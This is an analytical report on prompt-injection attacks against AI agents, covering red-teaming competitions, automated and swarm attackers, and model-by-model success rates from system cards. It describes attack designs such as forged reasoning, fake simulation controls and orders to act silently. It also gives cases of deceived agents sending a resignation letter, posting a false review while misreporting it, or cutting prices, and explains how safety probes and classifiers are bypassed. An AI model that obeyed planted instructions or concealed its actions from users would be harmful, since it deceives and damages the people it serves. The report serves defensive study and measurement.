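A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In all but seven of the 41 scenarios, a language model then scored how well the reply concealed the action, and in some it also scored whether the agent had given the user a false explanation.

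The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts, about 3% of which succeeded. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or controlling home devices, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. The published results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.

Attackers succeeded against all 13 models. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 4.8%. They succeeded at least once in 35% of the scenarios for Opus and 100% for Gemini. More capable models tended to be safer, but the tendency was weak and could easily be chance.

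Attacks worked more often on agents with ordinary tools (4.8%) than on those that operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). The coding scenarios used records of real sessions, while a language model simulated parts of some others. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this made the coding scenarios more like the models' safety training. If so, the artificial scenarios may overstate how vulnerable agents are in real use.

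Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. However, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the figures mostly reflect what that group could do.

### Attacks that spread from model to model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

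LLMail-Inject's entrants noticed that emails that beat the LLM judge also beat easier detectors. An attacker who can't observe the target might therefore do best by practising on the most resistant model available. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that anyone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

The 44 attacks available from Opus are a small sample for that conclusion. Participants could also reuse attacks across models, so some of the 44 may already have worked on another model. And many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. Chance affects each result, and a single replay can't separate it from real differences between models.

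A few attack designs spread widely. The largest group was 63 nearly identical attacks in which the attacker told the model it was inside a simulation and presented a fake set of controls. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. LayerX later used a puzzle game to deceive agents about their situation in a somewhat similar way. Other groups of attacks used prominently formatted lists of rules, or official-looking documents presented as replacements for the model's guidelines.

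Each of the four groups with the widest reach came from a single participant. One person's design could therefore work in many places with small changes, but this doesn't show that attackers in general were converging on the same design.

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts by technique. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, in line with Ye and colleagues' experiments. Emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6%. About half of all attempts gave the agent a legitimate-sounding reason for the action, as Radware's email did. These succeeded 3.5% of the time, hardly more than the average of 3.2%.

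These results give little support to OpenAI's view that the most effective attacks increasingly rely on social engineering, but they don't refute it. A typical attempt combined about four techniques, and crude excuses and carefully researched ones both counted as justifications. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have changed how well forged reasoning worked.

### How far a contest resembles crime

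CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that government institutes take part in these contests because the contests imitate adaptive attackers better than a fixed test can. CAISI helped analyse Gray Swan's competition and receives the competition's data to improve its own tests.

The two competitions give evidence of different kinds of adaptation. In LLMail-Inject, participants adapted to named defences with very little feedback. In Gray Swan's competition, participants had plenty of feedback but no separate defences to study, because the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack, knew which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They did not know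 which model they were attacking, because each had a made-up name.

Some of LLMail-Inject's winners switched languages to get past defences. In Gray Swan's competition, only 1,550 attempts used other languages and 1.9% of them succeeded, perhaps because there was no filter to evade.

The competitions' rules also influenced what people tried. LLMail-Inject gave extra points for solving a challenge early and for solving one that few others had. This encouraged people to work on the hardest defences, whereas a criminal would normally choose the easiest target. Gray Swan's concealment rule had an obvious effect, with 44% of attempts telling the agent to act silently or hide what it had done, though a thief who needs only one quick transfer might not bother to conceal it.

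Neither competition penalised failed attempts. Practice attempts can expose a real attacker, as David C noted, and real attackers also have to find out which tools the victim's agent has and what the victim is likely to ask it. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of an agent attacked in a single turn. But real attackers, unlike the entrants, can choose their victims, take months over an attack, and spread it over several exchanges.

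Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low success rate matters when agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, which is true if many of those inputs are hostile. The 0.5% for Opus is a share of deliberate attacks by motivated people, not of everything an agent reads, and a competition can't measure how many attacks an ordinary inbox contains. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of injections for testing detectors, addresses realism differently, by separating data gathered under a contest's special feedback from its own injections, each labelled with the date a live product detected it.

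### What a user could still notice

Agents that took the harmful action often failed to conceal it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action, its reply passed the remaining checks about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The other replies revealed something they were meant to hide or failed another requirement, such as offering a convincing false explanation. Counting harmful actions alone would roughly double the success rate of attacks on Gemini, to 16%.

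It is hard to say how many real users would have caught these slips, because the judge was a language model told to mark an agent down for small signs, such as a slightly uncertain tone. A person skimming a summary could easily miss such signs.

Some attacks also leave evidence outside the conversation. In one scenario, the user asked for a five-star product review, and the planted text told the agent to post a one-star review and report that it had posted a five-star one. The user could discover this by looking at the shop's website. The email about the deadline would still be in the inbox, marked as read. But checking every result this way takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and an agent that leaks private data may leave no evidence for the user to find.

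Dziemian concludes that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see, and that AI companies and security researchers are responsible for protecting them. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for agents, so this conclusion suits its business. An alternative is to show users more of what the agent did.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this for ordinary mistakes, using a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays a record of its work, with its plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people supervised the agent on three tasks, and the results were wrong in one of nine attempts at the easiest task and ten of twelve at the hardest. Participants found the record long and repetitive. One participant read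 in the record that the agent had added three items to a shopping basket and believed this, although the browser showed two.

The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and they often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable. This habit would make them seriously vulnerable to an injection written to look like a sensible part of the task.

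In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

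*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to an attack. People watched an agent use websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as pre-ticked boxes or misleading questions. They could stop the agent and take over. Their supervision helped the agent avoid more of the traps, but watching was mentally tiring and narrowed their attention, and some of the designs still worked. Unlike a hidden injection, these traps were visible on the page.

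People may not realise their attention has slipped, either. In interviews and observations for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 AI users could describe times when they had checked the AI's work less carefully, but they hadn't necessarily noticed at the time.

None of these studies hid an injection in the agent's material and measured whether a fuller display helped people find it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a narrower remedy, a confirmation card that shows the user what the agent is actually about to do, so that a deceived agent can't misdescribe it. The paper does not measure how many attacks people would catch with the card, or how soon they would tire of reading it.

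## An automated attacker trained against ChatGPT's browser agent

Competitions depend on people, who are slow and expensive, and the attacks they find quickly become outdated as models change. In December 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had trained a language model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacks this model found had already led to a security update.

### How the attacker practises

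OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an injection succeeded, much as Nasr and colleagues did against published defences. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection. The simulator returns a record of everything the agent did and its full reasoning, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker can repeat this several times before settling on a final version.

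ChatGPT's users can't see that full reasoning, so OpenAI thinks its automated attacker has a better chance of finding a weakness before outsiders do. Even the parts ChatGPT displays had helped Radware's researchers.

OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. First, it can cope with late and infrequent rewards. The attacks that worry OpenAI most, such as tricking an agent into making a bank transfer, take many steps, and the attacker may not learn until the end whether it has succeeded. Second, reinforcement learning lets OpenAI turn its most capable models into attackers, which should improve as the models do. Third, OpenAI can put large amounts of computing power into the search, which proceeds by trial and error as a human attacker would.

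According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders. OpenAI doesn't say how many new strategies the attacker found or how they differed from known ones, so it is hard to judge how much the automated search added.

### The resignation letter

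OpenAI published one of the attacks as a demonstration. The attacker sends the user an email that instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

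Like Radware's email, this one relies on a common request, and many tasks that require the agent to open the inbox could have triggered it. But its instructions had little to do with the user's task, and the missing reply might have alerted the user, though only after the agent had sent the letter.

The agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, and OpenAI doesn't explain why that didn't stop the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after the update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user how to proceed.

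### From a new attack to a new model

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. Records of those attacks can also reveal weaknesses in monitoring, in the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and in system-level defences. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique against its products, it can imitate it and put it through the same process. The December update included a retrained model for all Atlas users and stronger safeguards around it.

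OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update. The resignation email shows only that the retrained agent resisted an attack OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it aimed to make attacks more difficult and costly.

The Decoder objects to the comparison with scams, arguing that people can learn to recognise a scam, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. This is a fair point about responsibility, but retraining the agent is an attempt at such a fix.

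### A stronger attacker and some figures

OpenAI published much more about a successor in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains through self-play, at the same time as the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful attack that stays within the rules, and the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

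GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small number of files, such as the body of an email. But it usually sees the user's latest message, which a stranger planting an email would have to guess.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the accompanying post, compares the system with people on a copy of Gray Swan's competition and reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The 13% probably isn't the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because Gray Swan's entrants managed that in 35% of scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5. Some of GPT-Red's lead also comes from being able to test attacks on the target first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't do this, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

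GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models, and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. It then continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supply some of the figures missing from the December post. All the percentages in this table are attack success rates:

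| Attacks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning, direct injection | over 95% (GPT-5.1) | under 10% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gray Swan's curated attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The second row measures resistance to much the same kind of attacker OpenAI used in training, so it probably overstates both models' resistance to other attackers. Even a 0.21% success rate would give an attacker about a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent. GPT-5.6 also did worse on harder tests of this sort. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task they had left out of training. It resisted 89% of attacks on the test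 where it did best and somewhat more than half on the test where it did worst.

Gray Swan's attacks are better evidence because they came from outside OpenAI, in competitions held in early 2026. GPT-5.6 had resisted all the human attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 competition dataset, except one that the automatic grader had misjudged. The two tests count successes differently, but the contrast with 27.0% suggests that resistance to the 2025 attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to the 2026 ones.

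Some of OpenAI's older tests had stopped being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the model's August update scored perfectly against known attacks on connected services such as email, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already done so. OpenAI dropped that test for Astra.

### Thousands of attacks, but few ideas

OpenAI's releases differ in many ways, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from automated attacks. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained smaller models to resist direct injections from one of three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender, or one that kept learning through self-play. The models trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

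However, more successful attacks don't always make better training material. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reported that attackers trained this way often learn a small set of tactics, and proposed an extra reward for attacks that differed in style from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues later had the same problem when early versions of GPT-Red faced a single defender. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses gave the attacker an incentive to vary its approach.

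In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, a different team from AttriGuard's designers, tested how repetition affects the defence in *PIPETTE*. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. PISmith also produced more successful injections, 7,132 to 4,282.

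The team then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 new cases from AgentDojo with three attacks absent from the training. They repeated this with a version of Llama and with two training methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other, supervised training, taught the model to copy the actions it would have taken without an injection. The table gives the attack success rate of whichever of the three attacks did best:

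| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the biggest gap is 19 cases against 11, and that the team chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them on an unprotected Qwen. The other three gaps are only one or two cases each. The results show that a larger collection needn't give a better defence, but they are weak evidence that it tends to give a worse one. They also compare two trained models, so they don't show that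 training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both had some incentive to vary their attacks, but only in wording. For RL-Hammer, changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text counted as variation.

To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model graded how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training. Most later successes therefore seem to have added little new.

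PIPETTE, the team's own attacker, earns a bonus when a successful injection uses a strategy that is not on the list. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen, and training on its collection gave the strongest defence in every row of the table. That collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections on Qwen, so size did no harm when the attacks were varied. But the collections also differed in other ways, and the scores depend on a language model's judgement and on a single family of test attacks.

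The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who could revise their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded in at most 10% of cases on three models. Before the training, the same attack had succeeded against one of those models in 92.5% of cases. However, the attacker in these tests was a small model, and a Google DeepMind study later in November showed that the attacker's size can matter a lot.

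### What an attacker learns between attempts

A model can look almost invulnerable if a tester stops after one attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios, with each model as both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to make the defender break a rule, for example by revealing a password. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively and were still rising.

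The attacker kept the history of every round, but the defender started each round without it. This is more like someone opening a new chat for each attempt than continuing one long conversation.

Having more tries would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues tested the effect of learning separately in three of the scenarios. Given 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its earlier ones and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it succeeded in none. In another small experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A company could get some of this benefit by linking repeated attempts from the same source, but an attacker could make that harder by using several accounts.

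The benchmark probably exaggerates the gap between the first round and the last, because its designers revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The defenders also had no real tools and only produced text. Still, the average rates didn't show some serious weaknesses. Opus had the lowest overall rate, but in a larger follow-up it gave away a protected password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another scenario, only Gemini often accepted a forged claim of authority. A developer that tested its model on only a few kinds of task might never find such a weakness.

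### A swarm of attacking agents

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more help. It used 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together, the agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

The attacker tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user was booking a tutoring session and the injection tried to make the agent record health measurements. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because they wanted to test whether a model would follow a stranger's instructions at all, and a model might refuse a dangerous action only because it recognised the danger. They also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless actions to cause harm.

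The table shows the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded when its agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study:

| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
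| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon was by far the most robust target, but its measured robustness depended heavily on which model ran the swarm. Three weaker Gemini models each failed to beat Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, so a developer that tested only with those models would have recorded no successful attacks.

The swarm also did better when it could reuse what had worked in other scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents succeeded in 65% of scenarios when they started each one without a record of what had worked elsewhere, and in 95% when they could add each success to a shared collection of strategies. Reusing a good idea helps an attacker, even though it makes poor training material for a defender, which was the problem with RL-Hammer and PISmith.

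These figures don't estimate the risk of theft from someone using Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google places around its models, and a model might resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a harmless one. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Whether defenders can stay ahead

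OpenAI believes it can find attacks before outsiders do because it has full access to its models, knows its own defences and has vast computing power. The swarm study gives some idea of how much access helps. When an attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the target's reasoning, its success rate rose from 0% to 8% against Argon and from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash itself. The gain was only two percentage points against the two older models.

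A developer can also use its best model as an attacker before outsiders have access to it, and without the safeguards that might make it refuse. Criminals may have to use models whose weights anyone can download. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and DeepSeek's model never did. The developer's lead is temporary because downloadable models keep improving, so it has to retrain its agents before attackers catch up.

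The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one gap, so a defender has to close them all. The password leaks from Opus and the new attacks on GPT-5.6 show why average rates are only limited reassurance. But to rob somebody, a criminal also needs a suitable request from the user and an agent with useful permissions, and seldom has anything like the swarm's 320 tries with a score for each.

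Present evidence suggests that repeated retraining makes attacks considerably harder, especially for people with few attempts or weak models, but doesn't make an agent safe against a well-equipped attacker who can keep practising. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training the model alone, and OpenAI's own cycle includes changes to the safeguards around the model. An agent allowed to change the out-of-office setting but not to send email couldn't have resigned on its user's behalf, however persuasive the planted message was.

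## Claude's resistance measured from one release to the next

OpenAI's published figures compare only a few recent models. Anthropic's go back further because the company publishes a system card, a long report on test results, with each new Claude model. Outsiders can use these cards to follow attack success rates over about a year, although the tests also changed a lot in that time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. Rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with rates as high as 92%. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 a major improvement but wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

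### Hard and easy scenarios

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The reported rates are a little lower than this for ten attempts and far lower for 100.

The most likely reason, as in the US AI Safety Institute's tests, is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never worked in 37% of the scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average success rate would still be 4.7% per attempt, but the attacker would succeed about 34% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, which almost exactly matches the reported results. Other mixes of easy and hard scenarios would also match, and some attempts may have failed together because the attacks were similar.

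A company deploying an agent would want to know which kind of scenario its own set-up resembled, and the 4.7% average can't tell it.

### A benchmark that became too easy

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that Gray Swan maintains with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and hardly more often within 100 attempts. *Gray Swan*, a companion page, adds that Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected mistakes in the grading, so the scores from November and April may not be strictly comparable.

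Anthropic then retired ART. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the benchmark no longer distinguished them from one another or from competitors' models.

Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions, with help from the UK and US government institutes and several AI companies. The scenarios involve harm that is hard to reverse, such as leaking private data or making a payment. In July 2026, the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on many models. By September it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

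The change made the test informative again, but results from before and after it can't be compared directly. The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the much lower IPI figures for later models come from different attacks on different tasks, so their ratio doesn't measure how much Claude improved.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The July card allows a better comparison, because Anthropic ran the same tests on Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and Opus 5. It reports results separately for each surface, meaning the kind of environment an agent works in. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks, with ten attempts in each environment.

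The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Both models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Surface | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
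| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

Opus 5 did better on every surface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding and computer use, but the successes in coding were more widespread. About 15 of 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario, while about 45 of 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, spread over a third of the scenarios. A persistent attacker choosing a task at random would have had a much better chance of succeeding in coding than in computer use.

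The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that only months earlier OpenAI had said the problem might be unsolvable. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

The zero is a good result, but Opus 5 had Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 environments. Even with the safeguards, 129 environments are too few to rule out occasional failures. If 2% of similar environments were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find none about 7% of the time.

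A model's resistance can also vary widely between surfaces. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Claude Mythos 5 shows a similar contrast. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In the following month's card, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against it without safeguards, almost as many as against Opus 4.8. A buyer who saw only the Gray Swan result could have badly misjudged the risk of letting Mythos 5 browse the web.

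### Probes and the action classifier

The safeguards in these tests are the two layers of auto mode. Prompt injection probes scan tool results for planted instructions, and a classifier reviews Claude's actions before they run.

Suppose an email tells the agent to forward private messages to a stranger. The probes may flag the email when the agent opens it. If they miss it and Claude obeys, the classifier can still stop the messages from being sent. The attacker therefore has to write an email that the probes don't flag, that persuades Claude, and that leads to an action the classifier allows.

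If the probes and the classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. Anthropic says an attack must defeat the two layers independently, but they could share a weakness. An injection that fits closely with the user's task might look ordinary when it arrives and lead to an ordinary-looking action.

The browser results don't show how much each layer contributes, because Anthropic turned both on together. In the other two tests it used only the probes, which cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding but by less than 30% in computer use. The number of computer-use scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight with the probes on. That rise may well be chance, but it gives little reason to think the probes protected those scenarios.

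### A safeguard that sent requests to a weaker model

In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards against misuse. Anthropic tested Fable for prompt injection because most people will use it.

For the first time, the tests also included a feature called fallback. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a request that might help with a cyberattack, it can pass the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Classifiers for biological risks can do the same.

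Opus 5 did noticeably worse in the coding test than it had in July. Against the same version of Shade, with thinking on, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, up from 0.56%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 13 to 27. Opus 4.8 had handled 57% of the requests that received a valid response.

The effect on Fable 5.1 was larger. The attack success rate was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing Claude had therefore made the product more vulnerable to attacks on its users. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

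Those 369 requests were the ones that didn't set off the cyber classifier, so they may have contained weaker attacks or less dangerous tasks. They don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, and we don't know how it would have handled the other 95%. The combined figure matters more to users, since they get whichever model answers.

Fallback also affected the browser test, which now had 110 environments. Without safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), and 21 of them involved a fallback model. With auto mode on, no attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The only success in auto mode was against the earlier Fable 5, again after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classed all of them as low severity.

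### The same 40 scenarios with a better attacker

Gray Swan had meanwhile developed a stronger version of Shade for coding, with more training and more varied attacks. Anthropic ran it on the same 40 scenarios. All the models in the table used thinking, and the results include fallback.

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
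| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Anthropic reported a rate of 0.56% for Opus 5, then one of 90.93% less than six weeks later. Fallback accounts for some of the increase, but Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Against Fable 5.1, every success again came through the fallback model.

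Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive and doesn't think it reflects the attackers Claude will meet in practice. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios, and a real company would have time to notice an attacker making 200 attempts. These are reasonable objections to treating 90.93% as an everyday risk, but they apply equally to the original Shade, which also trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts. The low July figure therefore depended heavily on the limits of that particular attacker.

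The probes made individual attempts much less likely to succeed, particularly against Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore greatly help protect someone who encountered a single malicious file, but would be much less protective if an attacker could target the same person repeatedly without being noticed.

Sonnet 5, a cheaper model than Opus 5, had the lowest attack success rate without probes. It also did best in both browser tests without safeguards. Part of its advantage in the original Shade test comes from never falling back to an older model. Even so, Anthropic's most capable models are not always its most resistant.

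The September card also corrected a mistake. Gray Swan had discovered that the Claude 5 models were still thinking in tests labelled "without thinking", because the default settings had changed. In computer use without probes, the July attack success rate for Opus 5 "without thinking" had been 0.39%. When Gray Swan turned thinking off, the rate was 3.57%, compared with 0.18% when it was on. Developers who turn off thinking to save money may therefore lose some protection, although these figures cover only 14 scenarios.

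### How much the attackers adapt

Both cards cite Nasr and colleagues on the weakness of static tests, but Anthropic's own tests are adaptive to different degrees.

The original Shade coding attacker adapted to the scenarios and to earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the new models, so the test measures how well its existing methods transfer to them. A new model could do well because its training had removed the weaknesses Shade had learned to exploit, yet still have others that a fresh search would find.

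In the computer use test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the test cases, though Anthropic doesn't name the models the attacker practised against. In the browser test, red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. The July card called the browser test adaptive, but the September card did not. Auto mode reduces the success rate of these browser attacks to zero, but they were designed to deceive an older model, and nobody in the test revised them to get past auto mode.

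The IPI benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts gets 15 chances from that collection but can't learn from the first 14. People adapted the attacks while writing them for the competitions, and their success on a new model is another example of transfer.

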